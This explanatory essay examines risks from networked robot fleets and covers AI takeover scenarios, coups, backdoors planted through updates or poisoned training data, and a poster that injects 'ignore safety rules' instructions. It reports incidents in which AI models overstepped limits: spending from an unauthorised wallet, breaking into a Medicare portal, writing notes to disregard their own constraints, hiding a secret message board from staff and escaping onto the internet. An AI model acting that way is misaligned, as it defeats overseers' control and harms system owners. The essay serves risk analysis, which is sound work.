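# Risks from AI systems that act through shared networks of machines

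## What machines share, and how the risks differ from those of a single AI

Robotaxis, warehouse robots, delivery drones and household robots often work in fleets, groups of machines that one operator or maker runs through the same servers and software, and in some cases the same AI model. This saves money and lets one improvement reach every machine within hours, but a mistake or a hostile command can spread the same way. Researchers disagree about how much danger this adds and where it would come from. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They also expected the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

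Disagreements of this kind are easier to follow when each side writes down its threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, by what route, with what abilities and to what effect. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) used a routine from security engineering to write one for a ground robot that takes its plans from a language model in a data centre. They diagrammed every flow of data and marked the six places where data crosses the edge of a protected part of the system. At each place, they used a standard checklist to assess whether someone could fake an identity, alter data, deny having acted, read secrets, block the service or gain extra privileges. Then they followed three attacks from the point of entry to an unsafe movement. Their analysis covers a single robot and leaves out coordination among several. A threat model for a fleet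 should also include, as part of the effect, the number of machines that each route reaches.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 delivery robots in one city. Each robot carries groceries along the pavement and has its own motors, cameras, battery and computer. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, sorts the contents of such a system into four layers. The bottom layer is the sensors and motors. The second is the operating system and the software that carries messages between parts, and the third is the programs that perceive and plan. The top layer is cloud services, which include the update channel, the training systems and the shared models. The three lower layers sit mostly inside each robot, so the company has 1,000 copies of them, but all the robots share one top layer.

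Feng and colleagues also separate safety, which concerns accidental faults, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. They observe that in robots, faults and attacks often cause the same physical harm. Each thing the 1,000 robots share is therefore worth examining twice, once for a fault and once for a hostile command.

### Five things that 1,000 robots can share

A control server is a central computer that sends or relays instructions to the machines in a fleet. Here it assigns the orders and picks the routes. If it crashes, no robot gets a new order, and those that cannot continue without it enter a safe stop, the state a machine enters, usually by halting, when it cannot go on safely. One robot halted on a quiet pavement causes little trouble, but a thousand halted at once, some of them partway over a crossing, would obstruct traffic. An intruder with the dispatcher's password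 could do worse than a crash, for example by sending all 1,000 robots to the gates of one hospital. How much worse depends on which commands the server can give. If it can set only destinations, while a separate program on each robot brakes for obstacles and caps the speed, the intruder can block a street but will find it hard to run anyone down. Feng and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, which compare each command with physical limits before the motors act on it.

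Over-the-air updates, which are new software the company sends to the machines through a network, can bypass that protection because they can replace the braking program itself. If a programmer's mistake makes the robots brake half a second late and all 1,000 install the new version overnight, they all have the same defect by morning. A forged update could introduce such a defect deliberately, or delay its effect. Feng and colleagues describe an attack in which a compromised update channel, or tampered training data, plants a hidden behaviour in the robot's AI model. The behaviour stays dormant until the cameras pick up a particular scene, long after the break-in and far from it. The usual protections are a digital signature, which lets each robot reject software that the company did not sign, and a staged release, such as updating ten robots on the first night and the rest a week later.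 The signature does not protect against the programmer's mistake, since the company signed that version itself, and the staged release may well miss a behaviour that has not yet been triggered.

A shared model is one trained AI model that runs in many machines, or gives instructions to them from a data centre. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a system in which up to 96 robots pooled records of their own attempts at manual tasks. A central system retrained the model on the successes, with extra emphasis on those that resembled the run-up to a failure, and sent new versions back to the robots. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. In *SOP* (2026), a similar training system, new model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds.

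Because the delivery company's robots learn together, they also share blind spots. If the model mistakes a snow-covered kerb for level ground, all 1,000 robots make that mistake on the morning of the first snowfall. An attacker may be able to exploit these blind spots without any access to the company. Feng and colleagues give the example of a poster with an instruction to ignore safety rules, which a model that reads text in its surroundings might treat as an order. A poster that works on one robot is likely to work on the rest.

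Robots can also share a flaw without being connected, if they use the same battery, chip, code library or factory password. If one batch of battery cells fails below minus ten degrees, a cold night strands the fleet. An attacker who finds a flaw in one second-hand robot has found a flaw that all the others share. Similarly, IOActive (2026), a security firm, used the built-in login details of one robot lawnmower to gain the ability to command any of 267. The flaw may also come from a supplier. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, lists suppliers among the sources of risk and cites a doctored security package for the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software. Competitors' robots could contain a package like that too, so it could affect more than one company's fleet.

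Finally, the robots share remote assistance staff, who answer a robot's questions or guide it when it is unsure. Suppose the company employs 20 of them, and a power cut puts out the traffic lights across the city. All 1,000 robots send a request within minutes. At two minutes per request, the staff need 100 minutes to clear the queue, and the robots at the back stand still until then. An error in the staff handbook would also spread to the robots, but only as fast as the staff can answer requests. An attacker who steals a staff member's account can misdirect the robots that account is allowed to guide. If the system limits the account to one robot at a time, the attack is slow, and the other staff are well placed to notice it.

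### One centre, or messages between machines

The delivery company in the example has a centre, but engineers also build robot teams without one. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes centralised teams, in which one planner with a view of the whole assigns the tasks, from decentralised teams, in which each robot's own computer chooses its next step from what the robot senses and what its neighbours transmit. Hierarchical teams lie in between, with leaders that direct groups. If the delivery company were decentralised, a new order would go out by radio, nearby robots would bid for it based on distance and battery charge, and the best bid would win.

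A central planner concentrates "communication, computation, and decision authority at one node", according to *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026). If that node fails, the whole team can fail with it. When robots bid for tasks instead, the team loses only the robot that fails, and there is no central dispatcher whose password an attacker could steal.

In a network, the weakness lies in the messages, which can carry a fault, an intrusion or a harmful instruction from one machine or agent to the next. This spread is called contagion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a network of up to a million AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. One doctored image set off harmful instructions that passed from agent to agent, and the number of steps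 needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if each infected machine infects one more in every round, 1,000 robots take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The agents in the experiment were software and exchanged rich messages, so an infection would have much less opportunity to spread among robots that accept only bids from their neighbours.

Even with bidding, the robots would still install the same updates, and they could well run the same model. Karam and colleagues, for example, describe a method that trains robots on pooled information and then has each act on its own. A fleet with no control server can still have a single point from which someone can change every machine.

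Segmentation means dividing a fleet so that a fault or command in one part cannot reach the others. The company could split its robots into ten groups of 100, each with its own server and passwords, so that a stolen password would work on only one group. It would also have to split the update channel, or a bad update could still reach every group.

### Five differences from the story of a single AI

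Most writing on AI risk gives a single-agent account, a threat model about one AI system with one goal and its own actions, rather than about machines that share a network. The system is usually misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several threat models of misaligned AI. In one, the system evades human control with the help of deception, programming skill and long-term planning. In another, current training methods unintentionally produce the misalignment.

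Hammond and colleagues say that "the vast majority" of AI safety research deals with a single system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, say this focus assumes that human-level AI will eventually arrive as one monolithic system. Official summaries have become broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for accidents as well as intent. It is still natural to compare the risks from a fleet with those from a single agent, and they differ in five ways.

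Accounts of risk from a single AI start with a known culprit, but when a fleet causes harm, who or what is responsible may be the hardest thing to establish. If all 1,000 robots leave their routes at noon and drive to the river, a bystander cannot tell whether the cause is a stolen password, a corrupted map or a faulty model, and the company may need days to find out. Hammond and colleagues expect attribution to be difficult wherever many different agents interact, and warn that attackers may be able to pin the blame on someone else. The control server of a fleet with one owner can record every command, which should make attribution easier as long as no intruder has altered the record.

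The risks also differ in how an AI could reach many machines. In some single-agent accounts, the AI has to copy itself to other computers before it can do much harm, which takes skill and computing power. In the delivery fleet, the control server is already connected to every robot, and each robot's software accepts what the server sends. An AI or a person who took control of the server would not need to copy anything. Gong and colleagues note that a compromised cloud service can change what robots do merely by changing the information their AI model receives. A threat model therefore only has to assume much more modest abilities. But the attacker could reach only the fleet's 1,000 robots, unless a common part or supplier links them to other fleets. The wide-ranging attack on the United States that Vermeer and colleagues imagine uses such a link, a vulnerability common to many robots.

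Ordinary breakdowns happen at different times. In the 96-robot run that *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes, a robot had a fault every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted it while the others kept working, and the robots lost 1.3% of their total time to faults. At the same rates, the delivery company would have a fault about every two minutes and 13 robots out of action at any moment, which a few spares could cover. In a common-cause failure, many machines fail at once because of something they share, and the spares fail too. Estimates that treat breakdowns as independent will miss this risk. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to grow if many agents come to run on a small number of AI models.

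A fleet can also cause harm without any AI having aims of its own, through late brakes, cold batteries, snowy kerbs or a thief with a password. Better alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, would not prevent most of these harms, because a perfectly obedient robot carries out hostile commands as well as proper ones. Hammond and colleagues go further, claiming that capable AI agents can together produce disastrous results even when each is aligned with its own users and their objectives are very similar.

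The remaining difference favours the defence, because the company can reach every machine through the same shared point an intruder would use. It can bring 1,000 robots to a safe stop with one command and fix the vulnerability overnight with one update. Defenders would have no such central control over an AI that had copied itself across thousands of unrelated computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists segmentation and automatic shutdown among the ways to absorb an AI-enabled cyberattack, though it finds little evidence on how well such measures work for AI. The company loses its control if an intruder changes the passwords, and the halt command is itself a target for anyone who wants the streets blocked. In a staged update, the week's delay helps catch a bad update but leaves 990 robots unpatched against a known attack.

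### Who, if anyone, is in command?

Suppose all 1,000 robots stop at eight one morning and do not respond. A misaligned AI may have control of the server that commands them, or people may. Vermeer and colleagues consider lone criminals, organised groups and hostile states, and the company's own managers already have the passwords. It is also possible that a bad update stopped the robots and nobody is giving orders. A sceptic would add that staff will probably have them moving again by lunchtime. Each cause needs a different defence, since better AI training would not stop someone using a stolen password and neither measure would prevent a bad update. Anyone deciding what to guard against therefore has to settle first who, if anyone, is in command.

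## The view that an AI could take command of many machines

One view is that an AI would command the machines. Most people who hold it started with software in data centres and brought in machines when critics asked how software could hurt anyone. Holden Karnofsky published one of the clearest versions, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He uses "defeat" to mean that everyone would be dead, enslaved or locked up. He leaves the question of why AIs would want this for later, and asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that team up to overthrow humanity. He then works out who would win.

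### Numbers instead of superior intelligence

Karnofsky thinks an AI could be dangerous even if it were no cleverer than a person. The AI he describes can do what a person could do working remotely from a computer. Its advantage is that a great many copies of it could run at once, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI far cleverer than any person, able to outwit governments and invent new weapons.

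Karnofsky takes his figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the AI arrives around 2036. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and training the AI took 10³⁰ calculations, enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. So if the company used as much computing to run the AI as it had used to train it, it could run about 300 million copies for a year. If the training had taken only three months, the same hardware could run more than a billion copies at once. Karnofsky compares the 300 million copies with the staff of Google or Intel, which is less than a thousandth as large, and with the world's working-age population, 5 to 10% of which would be about the same number.

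The figures for the computing power needed to train and run the AI are both guesses about a system that did not exist, and the number of copies depends only on the ratio between them. If running the AI took ten times as much computing power and training it took no more, there would be 30 million copies, still over ten times the size of the American armed forces. Karnofsky assumed an early arrival date for the AI and says a later one would make the numbers larger.

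Karnofsky then argues that the copies could multiply. Each has the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so they can earn money and rent hardware to run more copies. Some can also look for ways to run more copies on each chip. He thinks there could soon be billions of them, with an economy of their own at least as big as the human one. That many copies with human skills and a wish to push humanity aside would be "a civilization-level problem" even if none of them were a genius.

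An AI with 1,000 copies could watch 1,000 cameras and steer each robot separately, which one person who broke into the delivery company's control server could not do. That would take about one in 300,000 of the copies in Karnofsky's estimate. The extra copies would make the fleet much better coordinated, though not physically stronger, provided that they worked together, which is a separate question.

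### "AIs have no bodies"

Karnofsky answers this objection by comparing AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation here and have only an internet connection. He thinks we should worry about those people, and therefore about AIs in the same position. They could make money, recruit allies by persuasion or threats, and operate robots and military equipment from a distance.

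He also expects people to give AIs control of many of the machines. Companies will put AI in charge of cars and robots because it is profitable, and armies may do the same with drones and aircraft. In his main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well during this period and don't rebel until they have a real chance of success.

People could still switch off the data centres. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs, and says they would need a "headquarters", meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might keep using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From there, he argues, they could build or take over enough equipment to win. He calls these examples speculative and cautions against relying much on any one of them. The argument still has a gap, because AIs with an office and a bank account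 would be far from able to defeat an army. Most of what they lacked would be physical things that somebody would have to make.

### Who would keep the power on?

Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risks, addresses that gap in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He points out that an AI, unlike people, needs a constant supply of electricity. If it killed everyone who runs the power stations, repairs the grid and makes the chips, it would soon stop running too. An AI willing to destroy itself could kill everyone without robots, and one that chose to rule people instead might not need robots either. But to keep running without people, an AI would need machines that can do all the work people now do to maintain it.

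In many older scenarios, nanotechnology fills this role, as microscopic self-copying machines that an AI could secretly build within weeks. Turchin knows that many readers find this far-fetched, so he imagines a world in which nanotechnology does not work and no AI is vastly superhuman. In his scenario, an AI first gains power in one country, hidden behind human leaders. It then builds robots that build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery made for human hands. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological and nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

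Turchin says the building stage is the dangerous one for the AI, because other countries could notice the factories and bomb them. He guesses that this stage might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. He also says the robot industry would have to grow, mostly in secret, to a size comparable to the whole world economy. A year looks very short for that, and he gives no calculation to support his guess.

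He does mention a case, "a fully robotized world, with every household owning a home robot", in which the AI could skip most of the building. People would already have built and paid for the machines, and the AI would only have to take them over. The same reasoning applies to real fleets, since the more of the economy's physical work networked robots do, the less an AI would have to build before it could manage without us. However, the kind of work robots can do matters more than how many there are. A million robots that can unload dishwashers are no substitute for a chip factory, and sceptics also emphasise the need for repairs and spare parts.

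### "Stuxnet, not Skynet"

In another version of the case, an AI sabotages whole companies and governments while hiding the damage, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges there while the technicians' screens showed normal readings. This differs from the open war that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, wages on humanity.

The scenario begins with an AI company that lets an AI adviser guide its decisions without fully understanding how the adviser works. The advice is good and the company does well. Companies that switch off their own AI advisers out of caution fall behind. The AI secretly takes over the systems of rival companies too, so that what look like several competing AIs are really one. It then helps to design useful, profitable robots, and within a few years competing countries depend on them in factories and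 armies. By then, the AI controls what officials see on their screens. If the AI then set out to kill people, it could do so fairly easily. Automating the economy beforehand would be harder, but people would have done most of that work willingly. The whole process could take twenty years.

In this scenario, owners hand over control of their machines for ordinary business reasons, so no one has to seize a control server. However, the scenario makes stronger assumptions about the AI, which must be far more capable than people and keep up a deception for years among rivals who have every reason to check on one another. The case of Stuxnet, a computer worm, suggests that such a deception would be hard to sustain, since a small security firm in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

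More recent versions combine these ideas differently. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the vastly superhuman AI and argue that current training methods would leave it with aims that nobody chose. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives robots a larger role. In its story, governments set aside special zones for a robot economy that AIs direct, and in the darker of two endings the AI kills people once it no longer needs them.

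Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious. They argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or conscious, because control over resources can help it with almost any task. But they insist that each step in such a scenario needs its own evidence. Worldwide disruption would not by itself mean that civilisation had collapsed, and a collapse would not mean extinction, since people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

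### Five premises

For an AI to take command of many machines and keep it, five things have to be true:

1. The AI has a lasting aim that goes against people's interests.
2. It gains access to the systems that command the machines.
3. The machines can do the harm.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. It can keep the machines running.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have a lasting aim and argues mainly that nobody could stop them. Turchin is mostly concerned with keeping the machines running, and "Stuxnet, not Skynet" describes how an AI might gain access to them. A reader can find any one of these arguments persuasive and still doubt that an AI could take command of many machines.

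Because all five steps must hold, the probability of the full story is the chance that an AI has a lasting aim, multiplied by the chance that an AI with such an aim gains access, and so on. Putting every step at 90% gives 59% for the whole, and putting every step at 50% gives 3%. Nobody has measured these figures. Each step must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, because the steps are related. An AI skilled enough to hide an aim from its makers is probably also good at getting into computers and avoiding notice.

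It takes fewer assumptions to argue that an AI could cause a smaller disaster. For example, an AI that used the 1,000 delivery robots to hurt people for one afternoon would not have to keep them running afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point, that a single action can have large consequences even if the AI does not operate for long or plan elaborately.

### Evidence of lasting aims

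In 2026 AI companies began to publish cases of AI misbehaviour from their own laboratories. OpenAI had described 19 by 16 October, Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then dismissed the concern by calling the money "effectively abandoned". In another, a model doing research bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

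In both cases the model was trying to finish the job people had given it. It ignored limits it had noticed, which is alarming in a system that might one day drive a van, but there is no sign in either case that it had a goal that continued after the task ended.

Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026) describes a case that comes closer. An unreleased model inserted instructions into the notes it writes for itself, including one to disregard its own constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected notes. In one passage, the model wrote, "You do not answer to corporations or governments". Such notes could carry an aim from one piece of work to the next. But the passage reads much like the prompts that users have long shared to talk chatbots out of their rules, and the model may have been reproducing that kind of text. Settling the question would require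 knowing whether the notes changed what the model did later, and in which direction.

Forlini also quotes an explanation from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio that involves no grand aim. In training, an automated grader rewards answers that look successful. When the grader fails to detect that a model cheated, it rewards the cheating, and the model cheats more often from then on. If the delivery company's shared model had learned to cut corners whenever nobody was checking, all 1,000 robots would do so. That would be dangerous, but the robots would still be trying to deliver groceries.

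The number 19 is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen. OpenAI said that the first six reports it published under its new disclosure rules described individual instances, and were not a full list of known cases or a sample of the full range of severity, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a wider collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

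In 2022 Karnofsky predicted scattered incidents of AIs trying to steal, lie or exploit security holes, and he expected the world to go on using AI regardless. But he put such incidents down to bugs and unusual conditions, so a sceptic could have made the same forecast. He thought the really dangerous AIs would behave well until they could win. This makes the premise that an AI has a lasting aim very hard to test from behaviour alone, because for most of that time an AI that was waiting would look the same as one without such an aim.

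### Evidence of access

The evidence on access is stronger. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

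OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that scale, Karnofsky's assumption that companies would run AI in enormous quantities no longer seems bold. The team emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and its staff took another day and a half to see the message. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

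An agent doing an ordinary task can therefore get into a system without the owner's permission, even when no one has told it to. This supports a large part of the access premise. But the portal publishes statistics and does not control any machines, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or set up continuing access. To take over the delivery fleet, an agent would have to get into the control server or the update channel, send commands that the robots accept, and keep its access while the company tried to remove it.

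*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Most of those transcripts gave a model no opportunity to reach a real system, so these figures don't give a meaningful rate of such incidents.

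These cases are good evidence that the models are skilled at breaking into computers, but much weaker evidence about their aims, because the models had instructions to attack what the testers had described as a mock target. This reading is disputed. According to a critic's list that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

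An AI could also gain control of many machines without breaking into them. Barez points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that robots now entering homes and hospitals run on the same kind of AI model as chatbots. If training had given such a model a harmful aim, the robots would already have that aim when they were delivered. Barez and his colleagues got several robots to do or plan hazardous things, but the researchers supplied the harmful aims. Their results show that a robot's model can act on a harmful aim it is given, but are not evidence that it would develop one on its own.

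The incidents are also evidence about whether people would stop an AI in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's models set up a secret message board during a cybersecurity test and swapped ideas about how to cheat. They used it throughout May and June, and staff did not notice for weeks. The models eventually got out onto the internet. Staff cleaned up the compromised system, and two days later the models got out again. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked into another AI company's network in July.

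In that case and in the Medicare breach, the slow part was finding out. Once OpenAI's staff knew about the attack on the other company, they were able to turn the models off. A thousand robots leaving their routes would be harder to overlook than a message board, so an open seizure of a fleet would probably be noticed sooner than these agents were. A takeover like Stuxnet would stay hidden, because the robots would keep delivering groceries until the day they stopped. In a crisis exercise, RAND has asked players how well officials would cope after that day.

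### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, tries to estimate the overall risk from the models the company had as of 15 July. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge. If such misalignment did exist, it considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is evidently more confident that its models have no hidden lasting aim than that it could contain a model that had one.

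METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

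This is evidence against the view that an AI was ready to seize the world's machines in the summer of 2026. It is much less reassuring about later models, because the verdict holds only while models' capabilities remain limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. The review covered only one company's models, so it is no guide to how easily an AI could take over a fleet of vehicles or robots.

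METR's second review, in November, covered the section on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Automated research and money are the two ways Karnofsky's copies multiply. If the July models had begun to speed up AI research, the limits that the October verdict depends on may not hold for long.

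## The view that people would seize the controls

Others think a person is the most likely commander of a captured fleet. Thieves, terrorists and governments clearly have aims, and some of them would have a use for 1,000 obedient robots, while it is hard to show that an AI has a lasting aim of its own. AI still matters as their tool, because an intruder with enough copies of an AI that follows orders could steer every robot separately.

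People could take control of a fleet in three ways: an outsider could break in, the maker or one of its staff could misuse the access they already have, or a government could force the maker to hand over control. Each needs a different defence. Digitally signing updates stops many outsiders, but it doesn't stop an engineer who holds the signing key or a government that orders the company to sign, because the robots would install the hostile update like any other.

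### Criminals, terrorists and hostile states

Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, since it is already in the home, office or port when it turns hostile. An attacker might do more than load malicious code onto it. If the robot has a capable AI model, the attacker could give it a malicious instruction and leave it to work out the details. Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible attackers and the harm they might do in a table, which reads as follows in condensed form:

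| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking a person or family, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | No entry |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Hostile states | Threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |

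The empty cell makes sense if every extra machine takes the attacker extra effort, but that may not be true of a fleet. IOActive needed the login details of only one lawnmower to command 267. Vermeer and colleagues imagine AI agents that hijack robots for hire, which would give individuals skills they lack and let them attack with less risk of injury or arrest. A lone attacker is kept out of the last column mostly by the weakness of today's household robots. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

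Their most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other driverless vehicles block the highways, keeping emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work within reach of the blasts, fires and fumes. The attack damages a significant part of the country's oil refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs may be slow, because robots do much of the repair work and nobody trusts them any more.

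Such an attack would require explosives as well as access to the machines. The machines would probably come from several makers, so the attacker would have to break into several fleets at about the same time or find a flaw that they share. Vermeer and colleagues therefore reserve their worst cases for states and groups with comparable abilities. The roadblocks would be much easier to create, because a car that stops blocks its lane, and one command could stop a whole fleet. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any of these scenarios.

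Their claim that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an adversary also depends on what the robots can do. The robots in their worst case can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, on their own computers. But their projections cover mobile robots such as warehouse robots, driverless vehicles and drones, few of which have hands. An update can change what a delivery robot tries to do, but it can't change the robot's body. A connected robot doesn't need to run AGI itself, because it can take orders from an AI in a data centre. A powerful onboard computer would matter most after the defenders had cut the connection.

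Every attacker in the table is human, but Vermeer and colleagues also write that a misaligned AGI could coordinate large-scale attacks, and that a rogue AI agent might exploit a flaw common to many robots. An agent that broke into the Medicare portal without being asked could presumably do the same at someone's request, so evidence about access bears on both views.

### Obedient machines and coups

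The people who run a company don't have to get past its defences as outsiders do, and neither does a president with an army of robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the people most likely to seize power with the help of AI are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

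The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. This has limited every ruler so far, since the ruler falls or the plot fails if enough of those people refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking. If such systems, and the machines they direct, did the work of the soldiers and officials, whoever commanded the systems would no longer need anybody's cooperation.

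A plot has far fewer chances to fail if it relies on robots that all run the same model instead of on human soldiers. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 1,000 soldiers to obey, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 robots running the same model get the same order, then to a first approximation they all obey or all refuse, so if the model has a 1% chance of refusing, the plotter has a 99% chance of complete obedience. The real gap is smaller, because soldiers take their cue from officers and from one another, and a coup can survive some refusals.

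Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make a coup more likely. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, such as fully autonomous military systems. And a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. A secret loyalty resembles the dormant behaviour that an intruder might plant in a robot's AI model, except that the maker plants it, so trusting the maker's signature would not protect customers.

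The danger depends heavily on which machines the plotter controls. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes coups in which plotters subvert the existing armed forces, private groups build their own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Seizing a civilian delivery fleet fits none of these well, because the fleet could block the streets around a parliament but could not hold the building against the police. The argument is strongest where armies and police forces buy autonomous machines in large numbers, or where a private company could build armed ones unnoticed.

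One remedy would be to make the machines refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. But a robot that judges which orders to obey can also disobey its rightful owner, which is what people who worry about misaligned AI want to prevent. A short, public list of orders that no robot in a fleet will carry out seems safer than complete obedience or broad discretion, though somebody would have to control the list.

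One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI then handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment was working, but if it kept power, the plotters would already have sidelined the people best placed to resist it.

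### Governments that can compel the maker

A government may be able to use a fleet of machines by giving orders to the company that built it, without having to break in. In the United States this worry is mainly about China, which has shipped 80 to 90% of the world's humanoid robots so far, according to *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026). Robert Little, a robotics business adviser, told Demaitre that American officials seem to see a risk beyond any single company because the Chinese government has authority over all companies operating in China. Vermeer and colleagues fear that if Chinese firms became the United States' main robot suppliers, China could use the machines for spying, sabotage and physical threats.

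A government with authority over a robot maker could also apply pressure without violence. Alden's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* lists withheld updates and remote deactivation among the dangers of foreign robots. If the delivery company had bought its 1,000 robots from such a maker, the government could threaten to switch them off and afterwards blame a software fault.

Neither Vermeer and colleagues nor Alden cites a case in which a government ordered a maker to turn robots against their owners. The closest evidence is an April 2025 report of a possible pre-installed backdoor that gave remote users full control of foreign four-legged robots. The law firm K&L Gates mentions the report in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A backdoor allows control no matter who installed it, but it is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because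 makers also install remote access for maintenance.

### The American listing of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US government acted on this worry when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment that national security authorities consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and the FCC denies that approval to anything on the list.

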